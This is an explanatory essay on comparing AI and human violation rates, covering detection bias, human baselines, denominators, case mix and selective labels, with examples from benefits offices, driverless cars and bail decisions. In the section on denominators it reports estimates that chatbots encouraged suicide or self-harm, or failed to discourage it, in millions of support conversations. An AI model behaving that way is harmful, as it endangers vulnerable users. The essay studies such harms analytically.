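# Comparing AI harms with human harms: violation rates, detection rates and fair baselines

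## What a recorded violation rate measures

AI systems now drive cars, read medical scans, write software and decide benefit claims, as people do. Both make mistakes and sometimes break rules, so people often judge AI systems by asking whether humans do worse. They usually answer by comparing two rates, such as crashes per million miles for driverless cars and for human drivers. These rates count only the mistakes that somebody noticed and recorded, and human mistakes and AI mistakes are not noticed equally often. The recorded rates therefore depend both on how often each group makes mistakes and on how often those mistakes are noticed.

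In a hypothetical benefits office, human clerks process half of the food assistance claims and an AI agent processes the other half. The agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task from start to finish with little supervision. The office assigns claims at random, so neither side gets the harder ones. After a year, the error log has four times as many entries for the agent as for the clerks, and the director is inclined to switch the agent off. On the numbers worked out below, that would double the error rate on the agent's half of the claims.

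### The terms

A *violation* is an act or error that breaks a stated rule or standard, whoever or whatever commits it. For the office, the rule can come from SNAP, the US food assistance program. State auditors count a SNAP payment as an error if it differs from the correct amount by more than a tolerance, which was $56 in fiscal year 2024 (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). A household that gets $40 too little still goes without that money, but under this rule no violation has occurred.

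A recorded violation rate can depend more on the choice of standard than on anything the worker does. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's notes of a consultation. AI reviewers judged whether each suspected error in the notes was real. On a fifth of the notes, the researchers changed only the reviewers' instruction, from a strict one to a lenient one, and the share of suspected errors that the reviewers upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of those same notes counted as containing a failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. In the benefits office, the same $56 rule applies to both sides.

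*Exposure* is the amount of activity over which someone counts violations, such as miles, decisions or tasks. Here it is claims processed. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define it as the opportunity for harm to occur. They point out that a raw count of AI incidents combines the scale of use, the frequency of harm per unit of use, and people's readiness to notice and report it. Dividing by exposure removes the scale of use but doesn't separate the other two factors, so a normalized rate can still mislead.

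The *true rate* is the number of violations, found or not, divided by exposure. The *recorded rate* is the number of violations that somebody noticed and wrote down, divided by exposure. The *detection rate* is the share of violations that come to light. For a single test or monitor, this is what medical statisticians call sensitivity. The *false alarm rate* is the share of cases without a violation that a check wrongly flags.

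A detection rate depends on both the worker being checked and the method of checking. A *detection channel* is any way a violation comes to light, and the food assistance program has at least two, one much more thorough than the other. Some states check cases briefly before they pay. In one state that Chohlas-Wood cites, experienced caseworkers needed under five minutes per case to check income alone. For the federal quality audit, state auditors draw a random sample of households, go back through each file, interview the household again and collect new information. The audit can find wages from a job that the applicant never mentioned, which a five-minute reading of the file usually misses because nothing in the file points to the job. The two channels would yield different recorded rates for the same payments.

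### From errors to log entries

Suppose one side processes N claims, with true rate t, detection rate d and false alarm rate f. It makes tN errors, and the checks catch dtN of them. The other (1 − t)N claims are sound, and the checks wrongly flag f(1 − t)N of those. Adding the two kinds of flag and dividing by N gives the recorded rate, r:

r = dt + f(1 − t)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the same equation for counts of disease. When violations are rare, the false alarms can outnumber the real finds. With a true rate of 1%, a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of just 1%, the recorded rate comes to 1.79%, and more than half of that is spurious. The benefits office avoids this by having a second person confirm every flag before it enters the log. If that person lets no false alarm through, f is zero and the equation shrinks to an identity:

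recorded rate = true rate × detection rate

It also assumes that the office records every error it finds. If a clerk notices a colleague's error and fixes it without recording it, the log looks the same as if nobody had found the error.

The identity holds for the clerks and for the agent separately. Dividing one by the other gives the relation that governs any comparison of records:

recorded AI-to-human ratio = true AI-to-human ratio × (AI detection rate ÷ human detection rate)

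Suppose the clerks err in 2% of claims and the office finds 10% of their errors, while the agent errs in 1% of claims and the office finds 80% of its errors. These figures are invented, but an office could plausibly find a larger share of an agent's errors where the agent logs every step and software reviews the whole log.

| | Clerks | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claims processed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
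| Errors made (true rate) | 200 (2%) | 100 (1%) |
| Detection rate | 10% | 80% |
| Errors in the log (recorded rate) | 20 (0.2%) | 80 (0.8%) |
| Errors nobody found | 180 (1.8%) | 20 (0.2%) |

The agent's recorded violation rate is four times the clerks', although its true rate is half theirs. The recorded ratio is the true ratio, one half, multiplied by the ratio of detection rates, which is eight (80% for the agent and 10% for the clerks). The agent would look worse than the clerks at any detection rate above 20%, which is twice the clerks' rate.

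The director sees only the recorded rates, 0.2% and 0.8%. The clerks' 0.2% could come from a true rate of 2% in an office that finds a tenth of their errors, a true rate of 0.2% in an office that finds all of them, or a true rate of 20% in an office that finds one in 100. More data of the same kind would not show which is right. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) proves this for incidents that residents report. Over a long period, the number of observed incidents per day approaches the number that happen per day multiplied by the chance that anyone reports a given incident, so infinitely many combinations of the two can produce the same observed number.

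Once false alarms are removed, the log still gives a minimum, because the agent made at least as many errors as the office has confirmed. Mengesha and colleagues use public databases of AI incidents as a lower bound on harm. The agent's recorded error rate is four times the clerks', so the agent actually errs less often than the clerks if the office is less than a quarter as likely to catch a clerk's error as one of the agent's. To find out whether it is, the director needs evidence from outside the log, such as a new audit of randomly chosen claims handled by the agent and by the clerks.

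Epidemiologists call this problem surveillance bias, which Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero (2023), in *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer*, define as a difference in the frequency of a condition that comes from how people detect it and not from the actual risk. Many hospitals report blood clots after surgery as a measure of quality, and *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (2013) explains that clinicians who order more scans find more clots and so worsen their hospital's score. In patients with severe head injuries, *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* reports higher clot rates where doctors scanned more: 5.5% where they scanned only on clinical grounds, 15.1% where they scanned everyone on day seven, and 20.7% where they scanned twice a week. These were different groups of patients, and each of the two higher figures comes from a single group,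 so scanning may not account for the whole gap.

Similarly, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that AI companies that invest more in detection find more violations. Ranking companies or workers by recorded rates therefore gives them a reason to look less hard. The benefits office could lower the agent's recorded rate from 0.8% to 0.1% by cutting its checks until they caught one error in ten, without preventing any wrong payments.

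### The errors nobody finds

The last row of the table shows the *undetected remainder*, which is the number of violations never found divided by exposure. It equals the true rate times one minus the detection rate, which is 2% × 0.9 = 1.8% for the clerks and 1% × 0.2 = 0.2% for the agent. The clerks' true rate is twice the agent's, but their undetected remainder is nine times as large.

This number matters in its own right because the office can correct the errors it finds. In the brief checks that Chohlas-Wood describes, a reviewer who spots a mistake sends the case back to the original caseworker before any money goes out, and the household then gets the correct amount. If every error the office found were caught and corrected at that stage, the only wrong payments would be the ones it missed, 180 per 10,000 claims from the clerks and 20 from the agent, a gap that matters more to the households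 than the true rates do.

An error that is found may still go uncorrected. Chohlas-Wood's study simulates AI checks on caseworkers' decisions. It assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a file and that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged to them. Nobody has yet measured either figure in a working office. If the second figure held for the invented agent, reviewers would correct 64 of its 100 errors, and 36 wrong payments would go out instead of 20. A correction can also come too late. A reviewer who discovers the mistake a year later cannot give a family back the meals it went without, and in some kinds of work, such as driving, the harm is complete before anyone could step in.

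### When the bias flatters the AI

The same identity can make the agent look better than it is. If we swap the two detection rates and keep the true rates the same, the office finds 80% of the clerks' errors and 10% of the agent's. The recorded rates are then 1.6% for the clerks and 0.1% for the agent, so the agent looks sixteen times better when it is only twice as good. Undetected errors remain in 0.4% of the clerks' claims and 0.9% of the agent's, so the agent leaves more than twice as many errors undetected per claim even though it errs half as often. Even an agent that erred in 4% of claims, twice as often as the clerks, would have a recorded rate of 0.4% and look four times better than they do.

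Something close to this happened at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which pays benefits to the survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. Since 2020 an automated system has granted some of these claims from start to finish, and staff handle the rest. The system applies fixed rules that officials wrote; it is not an AI agent. The department's inspector general (VA OIG) found in *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) that staff decisions and automated decisions went through different quality checks. The checklist for staff decisions covered the summary of evidence, the handling of the claim and the decision as a whole. The checklist for automated decisions mainly covered whether the system had read the data correctly, followed its own rules and reached the right outcome. It omitted several things that the law or the department's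 manual requires in a decision or a letter, so a reviewer could complete it correctly without recording that they were missing.

The inspectors then drew a random sample of 160 from about 8,100 automated grants and checked them against the full requirements. Nearly all had at least one legal or procedural fault, most often in how the decisions listed the evidence. The inspectors found only nine errors that changed what a survivor received, which scales up to roughly 418 decisions, or 5%, with a 90% confidence interval from 124 to 713. They cautiously reported the rate of these errors as "at least 2 percent".

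The benefits agency defended separate checklists by saying that those for staff look for human variation, which a rule-following program does not have. The argument has some merit, since a program with fixed rules does not get tired. But it repeats a built-in fault in every case the fault touches, so one item missing from its checklist can leave many errors unrecorded. An analyst had reported the main fault in April 2020, noting that automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. Officials closed the report the same month without acting on it, and inspectors found the same fault in decisions from 2023 and 2024. The agency has since revised the checklist, and VA OIG closed that recommendation as implemented on July 8, 2026.

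The inspectors sampled only automated decisions, so they had no true rate for staff to compare with the 5%. Their findings therefore don't establish that the automated system did worse than the staff. Officials told them that field staff, too, often ignored one procedural rule, which required a long written explanation of each decision.

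## Which humans to compare with

Suppose the benefits office does a full audit and learns that the true error rate is 1% of claims for the agent and 2% for the clerks. The director still has to decide whether 2% is the right standard for the agent, because it is an average over clerks who work very differently.

Say the office has ten clerks, who process 1,000 claims each. Three of them rush and make 50 errors each, six make eight each, and the best clerk makes two. Together they make 200 errors in 10,000 claims, the same 2% as before. Whether the agent looks good or bad now depends on the *human baseline*, the rate at which specified people or institutions commit violations when doing the same work. The table's figures are all invented.

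| Human baseline | Errors per 10,000 claims | Agent working alone (100 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten clerks | 200 | Better |
| Median clerk | 80 | Worse |
| The seven clerks who don't rush | 71 | Worse |
| Best clerk | 20 | Worse |
| All ten clerks plus a second reader | 60 | Worse, but the comparison is unfair |
| Clerks checking the agent's drafts | 120 | Better |

### Average, careful or best

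The average is the right baseline if the agent would take a random share of everyone's claims, and errors on that share would fall by half. If the agent took over only the three hurried clerks' claims, their errors would fall from 150 to 30. If it took over only the other seven clerks' claims, errors would rise from 50 to 70. The director therefore needs to know whose work the agent would replace.

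Nielsen (2023), in *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human*, argues that an AI system only has to outperform the human who is available, who will typically be of average ability. Nielsen adds that in remote areas of poor countries, nobody may be available. The British accident prevention charity RoSPA, however, warns that aggregate comparisons can mask differences in drivers' experience, impairment and conditions.

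An average also depends on who is in the sample. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That suits its purpose of measuring how close AI systems come to general human ability, but the sample would make a poor baseline for the benefits office, since most of those adults have never processed a claim.

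A careful and competent worker has the necessary skill and uses it. In the example, a baseline of such workers leaves out the three clerks who rush, and the agent no longer passes. The director has to pick the careful clerks by their conduct, such as whether they read the whole file. Picking those with the fewest errors would set the baseline error rate too low, because some of them were just lucky that year.

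*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan and interpret research experiments, uses the best human attempt at each task as its baseline. The researchers recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task. Beating the best attempt is good evidence of ability, though this usually gets harder as more people attempt the task. The best attempt is also a poor baseline for decisions about staffing an office, because the best clerk can't process every claim.

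### Raw errors and errors after review

An individual's raw error rate is the share of decisions that the person gets wrong before anyone checks them. An institution's error rate after review is the share that are still wrong when they reach the public. If reviewers correct a share c of the errors in time, and don't spoil any sound decisions, the two are related by:

error rate after review = raw error rate × (1 − c)

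Suppose a second reader corrects 70% of the clerks' errors. The clerks' error rate then falls from 2% to 0.6%, which is lower than the agent's 1%. But the agent's rate is measured before any correction, so this comparison credits the clerks with the second reader's work. For a fair comparison, the second reader has to check the agent's decisions too.

The outcome then depends on how many of the agent's errors the reader corrects. If the reader corrects 70%, the agent's rate of wrong payments falls to 0.3%. If the reader corrects only 20%, the rate is 0.8%, which is higher than the clerks' rate even though the agent errs half as often. The two rates are equal at 40%. The office can't assume that the reader will correct 70% of the agent's errors, as with the clerks', because someone who has spent years learning how clerks go wrong may well miss unfamiliar kinds of error.

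The opposite mistake is to compare an AI product, with all its filters and human checks, with one unaided person. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) separates three things an evaluation might measure: an AI model on its own, a model built into a larger system, and a person with access to either.

A person assisted by AI can do better or worse than the AI alone. In the table's last row, clerks check the agent's draft decisions. They correct 50 of its 100 errors but wrongly change 70 of its 9,900 correct decisions, which leaves 120 errors. If they had left the correct drafts alone, only 50 errors would have remained. Where workers already use AI, the assisted worker is also the realistic alternative to full automation. Even the experts in *TasteVal* used the same AI coding model as the systems under test, though they couldn't use AI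 to design experiments or interpret results.

### Baselines in AI evaluations

Researchers often compare AI systems with people on a fixed set of test questions, but their reports can leave it unclear what the people did. In *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) checked 113 of these human baselines against a framework they drew from research on measurement theory and AI evaluation. They also turned the framework into a reporting checklist. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI robustly, despite frequent claims of "super-human" performance.

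*HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on benchmarks that ask AI systems about images. Of the 49 that include a human baseline, only one gives a time limit for the people who took the test, and only one gives the screen resolution. A person who has ten seconds to study a chart may make many errors they would avoid with ten minutes, so without the time limit a reader can't tell whether a human error reflects ability or haste.

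Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, developers that use a human baseline should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. A developer that provides no human baseline has to explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

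### What law and policy have chosen

Lawmakers have had to name a baseline for driving. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport minister to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without those vehicles.

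Meeting the first aim does not guarantee the second. If driverless taxis replaced careful taxi drivers and drove exactly as safely, they would meet the first aim but leave the roads no safer. Cheap rides could also lead to more journeys, so that crashes rose even as the rate per mile fell. In its draft statement, published in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) consultation, the government expects the first aim to deliver the second, because average drivers include people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired. That is plausible, but it depends on which drivers the vehicles replace.

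According to the consultation, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had put forward three candidates for the standard: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Act allows a standard equal to or higher than that of a careful and competent driver, and the draft sets "equivalent" as a minimum. The department argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that adding one to international requirements would delay the safety benefits.

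In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which use a similar baseline. They require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

British law already holds human drivers to a "careful and competent" standard, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes, but the standard doesn't specify a crash rate. The department considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Driverless fleets in Britain are too small to give statistically significant results soon, the collision records have gaps, and crash figures would be available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. The department's draft instead lists behaviours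 that officials can test, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter interpretation of "careful and competent", under which a driver must be good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

If a developer does use data from human drivers, the draft says those drivers should be unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, and the places and circumstances should be comparable. To calculate a crash rate for such drivers, the developer would have to separate their crashes and miles from those of other drivers. The draft is not final. The consultation ran until September 9, 2026, and according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), the statement was due to go before Parliament in 2027. The minister can't use the Act's power to authorise vehicles until a statement takes effect.

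In 2016 Germany's transport minister put the question to a panel of lawyers, engineers, philosophers and industry figures. The panel, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), concluded that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". This baseline covers all human drivers, including bad ones, so it is easier to meet than the British one. Even after a system meets it, the commission says the technology should prevent accidents wherever practically possible, and manufacturers must keep improving vehicles they have already delivered where that is feasible and reasonable.

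Courts already have a general-purpose human baseline. Rane (2024) explains in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that American law often judges people's actions by what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances. In practice, this standard can move towards what the average person does. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, research on negligence shows that jurors care more about how common a precaution is than about its cost or effectiveness, although most scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more.

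Some forty scholars discussed how to apply this standard to AI agents at the Workshop on Law-Following AI in Cambridge in August 2025. The published proceedings describe "substantial reasons to doubt" that the human baseline is the correct one, and cite a proposal that Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, sets out. A court would treat an algorithm as negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for everyone doing the same thing, human and AI. If AI systems do a share s of the work:

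combined rate = s × AI rate + (1 − s) × human rate

When only one AI system is in use, its rate exceeds the combined rate for people and AI if and only if it exceeds the human rate, so the test amounts to comparing the system with the average person. The test becomes stricter when better systems arrive. Suppose clerks who err in 2% of claims handle half the work, and an AI agent that errs in 0.5% handles the other half. The combined rate is 1.25%, so a new agent that errs in 1.5% of claims would be negligent under this test, even though it errs less often than the clerks.

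Diamantis argues that this rule would encourage firms to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and no others. In the example, that is true only if the newcomer would take claims from the better agent. If it would take them from the clerks, the rule would discourage a release that would have reduced errors. The rule also works only if the court knows the true error rates. A court relying on the office's original error log would find the agent negligent even though it makes half as many errors as the clerks.

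### Should AI meet a higher standard than people?

The argument against a higher standard for AI is that it can allow preventable harm. This happens if an AI system causes less harm than the people who now do the work, and the stricter standard keeps those people doing it for longer. Nielsen applies this argument to driving. An insurance study found 93% fewer injury claims for one company's driverless cars than for human drivers, and Nielsen calculates that if deaths fell by the same proportion, delay would lead to almost 40,000 avoidable deaths a year in the United States. This calculation applies one company's injury claims data to every fatal crash in the country, and Nielsen concedes that the 93% reduction may not carry over to deaths.

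Even if the first premise holds, a stricter standard might improve the system as well as delay it. Suppose the office could deploy its agent now, with an error rate of 1%, or wait a year for one with an error rate of 0.5%. At 10,000 claims a year, waiting adds 100 errors in the first year and prevents 50 in each later year, so the extra errors are offset after two years of using the better agent. But if the developer would have improved the first agent just as quickly anyway, waiting only adds errors. The dispute therefore depends on whether developers would make the same improvements without the pressure of a stricter rule.

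The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises 80 responses to a call for evidence. Some respondents expected a higher safety standard to bring longer checks, higher costs and fewer companies in the market. Others thought the public would accept driverless vehicles only if they were much safer than human drivers, in which case a lenient standard could also slow adoption. Many respondents had a stake in the outcome, and Britain had no large driverless fleet on which to test either prediction.

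Others argue that any human baseline sets the bar too low. Diamantis assumes that AI can and should outperform people on many tasks, so a system that only matches them may cause avoidable harm. Some respondents to the British government made the same point about self-driving vehicles, which don't get distracted and may detect objects that people miss. They thought a standard equal to careful human driving suggested that the government accepted the current number of road deaths.

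This objection is much stronger against using the average driver as the standard than against using the careful driver, who is already sober and attentive. It also depends on the assumption that a system with better senses will be better overall. Respondents in the same exercise warned that automated vehicles might be consistently wrong in certain situations, and that people react better to new situations. A regulator could still start from the human standard and raise it as the technology improves, as several respondents wanted.

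Another complaint is that a developer whose system has hurt someone may excuse the harm by saying that humans do worse. Even if that is true, a low overall rate of harm doesn't show that this particular harm was unavoidable. The US benefits agency whose officials closed a fault report in 2020 could not have defended that decision by showing that its staff made more errors than its software. The officials knew about the fault and could have fixed it.

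Defenders of the comparison can answer that almost any error looks avoidable afterwards. If each one counted against the AI system, while people's errors passed as normal, the office would keep the worse of its two options. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving deals with this by separating licensing from liability. It accepts residual risks that are "technologically unavoidable" if the overall balance is positive. It compares driverless systems to airbags. If an airbag inflates when it shouldn't and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything that people could reasonably expect to reduce the risk. On this view, a better record than human drivers can justify putting a system on the road, but its maker must still fix the faults that it reasonably can.

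Philosophers have argued about double standards mostly in relation to transparency. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs their argument in two premises:

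1. Opaque AI decision makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

The first premise has some support. People often give reasons after the fact that don't match how they reached a decision, and Young (2022) reports that some psychologists think people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide. Hill disputes the second premise, arguing that human reasoning may be hidden, but it is much the same from person to person and has changed little over a long time, so we know roughly what it will and won't produce. Hidden processes in AI systems are more varied and change quickly, and they could produce harms that no human decision maker would. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) avoids the double standard by grounding the demand for transparency in the autonomy of the people affected, which an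 opaque procedure can threaten whether a person or a machine carries it out.

The public seems to judge AI systems more harshly than humans in one respect. In one of the two studies in *The AI Double Standard* (2024), a bad act by a single AI agent lowered people's moral opinion of AIs in general more than the same kind of act by a person lowered their opinion of humans in general. The difference did not appear in the other study, where participants judged only the assistants in an organisation. The researchers speculate that people expect AIs to behave better than humans, so AI misconduct surprises them more.

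Hill's point is a reason to ask for more evidence about an AI system's error rate, but not necessarily for a lower rate. The clerks' 2% error rate is a fair guide to next year if the same ten people do the same job, but a software update could change the agent's 1% overnight on every claim it handles.

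## Counting the same violations over the same work

After choosing which humans to compare the agent with, the director of the benefits office still has to decide what counts as an error and what to divide the errors by. Both choices have to be the same for the clerks and the agent. Otherwise they can do equally good work and still get different error rates, even if an audit finds every error.

### Per claim, per hour or per patient

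Suppose a clerk processes four claims an hour with an error rate of 2%, and an AI agent processes 100 an hour with an error rate of 1%. The clerk makes 0.08 errors an hour and the agent makes one. The agent therefore makes more than twelve times as many errors an hour, even though its error rate per claim is half the clerk's.

The office has a fixed number of claims to process, so the rate per claim shows which worker would leave fewer families with the wrong payment. The agent's speed matters for deciding how closely to watch it, because a faulty update that goes unnoticed for eight hours can affect 800 claims, while a clerk who has misread a rule can affect 32 in the same time.

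Choosing a denominator is harder in health care. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes three that a hospital could use: every output of an AI model, whether or not a clinician sees it; only the decisions in which the AI makes a recommendation and a clinician responds; or every patient encounter in which an AI system is active in any way. The table applies all three to an invented hospital that records 30 harms in a year.

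| Denominator | Number in the year | Harms per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI model outputs | 2,000,000 | 1.5 |
| Decisions where a clinician responds to an AI recommendation | 60,000 | 50 |
| Patient encounters with AI active | 10,000 | 300 |

The highest rate is 200 times the lowest, for the same 30 harms. A seller of the system would probably prefer to quote the lowest. But unaided doctors produce nothing equivalent to a background model output, so nobody can calculate a matching rate for them. Comparing the system with unaided doctors requires a unit that applies to both, such as the patient encounter or the diagnosis.

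Hospitals often can't calculate the middle rate either, because most electronic health records don't show which decisions involved AI. Santoro finds a similar gap in hiring, where nearly all of the largest American companies use software to track applicants but nobody knows how many decisions AI influences. Driving is the exception, since companies and regulators can count miles.

Rates per user and per message can also differ widely. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed signs of a mental health problem such as psychosis or mania, according to the heise online news report *ChatGPT*. These are signs of illness in users, not violations by the chatbot, but the arithmetic would be the same for violations. If 10,000 users sent 100 messages each, those percentages would mean seven users and 100 messages, an average of about 14 messages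 from each of the seven.

A rate per user also rises the more people use a system. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.1% of conversations and a human adviser does so in 0.2%. If people talk to the chatbot five times a week and the adviser once a week, the chatbot gives dangerous advice half as often per conversation but 2.5 times as often per person per week.

To make such choices explicit, Mengesha and colleagues write each question in a fixed form: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur in this period? They apply this form to conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They estimate that chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations in 2024 and in 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The rate fell from 60% to 33%, but the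 number of conversations that went badly rose by two thirds. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot.

### Easy and hard cases

Two workers can process the same number of claims but do different work if one gets harder claims. So far the benefits office has assigned claims at random. Suppose now that 80% of its claims are easy and 20% are hard, that it sends most of the hard ones to the agent, and that an audit finds every error.

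| | Clerks | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy claims | 96 errors in 9,600 (1%) | 32 errors in 6,400 (0.5%) |
| Hard claims | 24 errors in 400 (6%) | 108 errors in 3,600 (3%) |
| All claims | 120 errors in 10,000 (1.2%) | 140 errors in 10,000 (1.4%) |
| Reweighted to 80% easy, 20% hard | 2% | 1% |

The agent's error rate is half the clerks' on both easy and hard claims, yet its overall rate is higher. This happens because the agent's overall rate mostly reflects its 3,600 hard claims, while the clerks' mostly reflects their 9,600 easy ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

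To correct for the difference in *case mix*, the director applies the same weights to both sides:

reweighted rate = share of easy claims × error rate on easy claims + share of hard claims × error rate on hard claims

With the office's mix of claims, this gives 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2% for the clerks and 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1% for the agent. The office would see these rates if it assigned claims at random. If the director had looked only at the overall rates and moved hard claims back to the clerks until both sides had the same mix, total errors would have risen from 260 to 300.

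In this example the agent has the lower overall error rate whatever the weights, because it is better at both kinds of claim. The weights affect which side does better only when each side is better at one kind. If the agent erred in 8% of hard claims, the two sides would have the same overall error rate when 80% of claims were easy. The agent would do better than the other side with a larger share of easy claims and worse with a smaller one. The director should therefore use the mix of claims that the agent would get, and publish the separate rates so that an office with a different mix can redo the calculation.

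Reweighting removes only the differences that somebody recorded, so the comparison is still unfair to the agent if it gets the hardest of the hard claims. Reweighting also relies heavily on small groups. The clerks' 6% comes from only 400 claims, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 8%. If the clerks had handled no hard claims, reweighting would be impossible.

The grouping must also be based on the claim as it arrived. Suppose the office labels a claim "hard" whenever it needs a second review, and the agent's muddled notes cause many of those reviews. Adjusting for difficulty would then hide a problem the agent created.

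*Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data about AI coding agents. It examines how signs of human collaboration on the agents' proposed code changes relate to whether projects accepted the changes. The association went in one direction across all the agents combined and in the opposite direction within each agent. Comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers face the same problem, because some roads and cities are more dangerous than others.

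### Errors that a decision hides

An audit can find a wrong benefit payment by rechecking the file and the household. In some work, the decision prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. An American judge may release an arrested person without payment until trial, or may demand cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to get out. If the judge releases someone who is then arrested for a new crime, the error is visible. But if the judge demands bail, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released without it, so the record doesn't show which demands were unnecessary.

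This is the *selective labels* problem. A judge who demanded cash bail from everyone would have no visible errors of release. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive beyond criminal justice. For instance, a bank doesn't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

One way to fill in the missing outcomes is to assume that people who were jailed would have behaved like released people of the same age and with the same criminal record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, explain that this can fail because the judge may have jailed someone for a reason that isn't in the data. They describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues that filled in many of the outcomes by using the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. In its simulations, an algorithm could cut crime by up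 to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. But for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in such outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues (2025) avoided some of this guesswork in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by running a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA is a simple score based on a person's age and criminal history, which a formula turns into a recommendation for release or cash bail. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of cases and made the final decision in all of them. The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests.

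Because the assignment was random, the two halves should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge either releases such a person, which is a visible success, or demands cash, which is an invisible error. If visible successes rise, invisible errors must fall by the same amount. Suppose that, per 1,000 cases, the judge correctly releases 600 people without the recommendation and 620 with it. The recommendation has then prevented 20 unnecessary demands for cash, although nobody knows whether the number fell from 100 to 80 or from 200 to 180.

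In the trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation somewhat more often after seeing it, but decisions did not become significantly more accurate. Neither type of error changed significantly.

Comparing the judge with the PSA alone is harder, since the PSA never made the final decision. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the study with the same title, give the numbers for the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the recommendation:

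| | PSA recommended release | PSA recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 510 | 195 |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 89 | 149 |

When the judge and the PSA agreed, they were both right or both wrong, so those cases cancel out. In the 195 cases where only the PSA favoured cash, the judge released the person and the outcome is visible, but it isn't visible in the other 89 disagreements. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results the PSA could have had, given what they observed in both halves of the trial.

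Even with that uncertainty, the PSA alone would have demanded cash unnecessarily in a substantially larger share of cases than the judge did. The difference in releases followed by a new arrest was generally not significant. The judge's decisions were clearly preferable if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. At the lower ratios the researchers tried, neither was clearly preferable. They repeated the exercise with Llama 3, an open language model, which was also harsher than the judge.

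The researchers present these results as an illustration of their method, because the data cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and the PSA is a points system, so neither result shows how a current AI model would perform. Counts of new arrests also leave out crimes that the police never solve, so even the visible errors give a recorded rate rather than the true one.

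In a second trial, in Utah, judges were instead harsher than the PSA. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases that judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. In 52.7% of the cases where judges did not see the PSA, they demanded cash bail although it favoured release. The reverse disagreement occurred in about 5%. Here, the more harmful an unnecessary demand for cash bail is, the stronger the case for showing judges the recommendation. So a finding that an algorithm is harsher than judges in one county may not apply to judges elsewhere.

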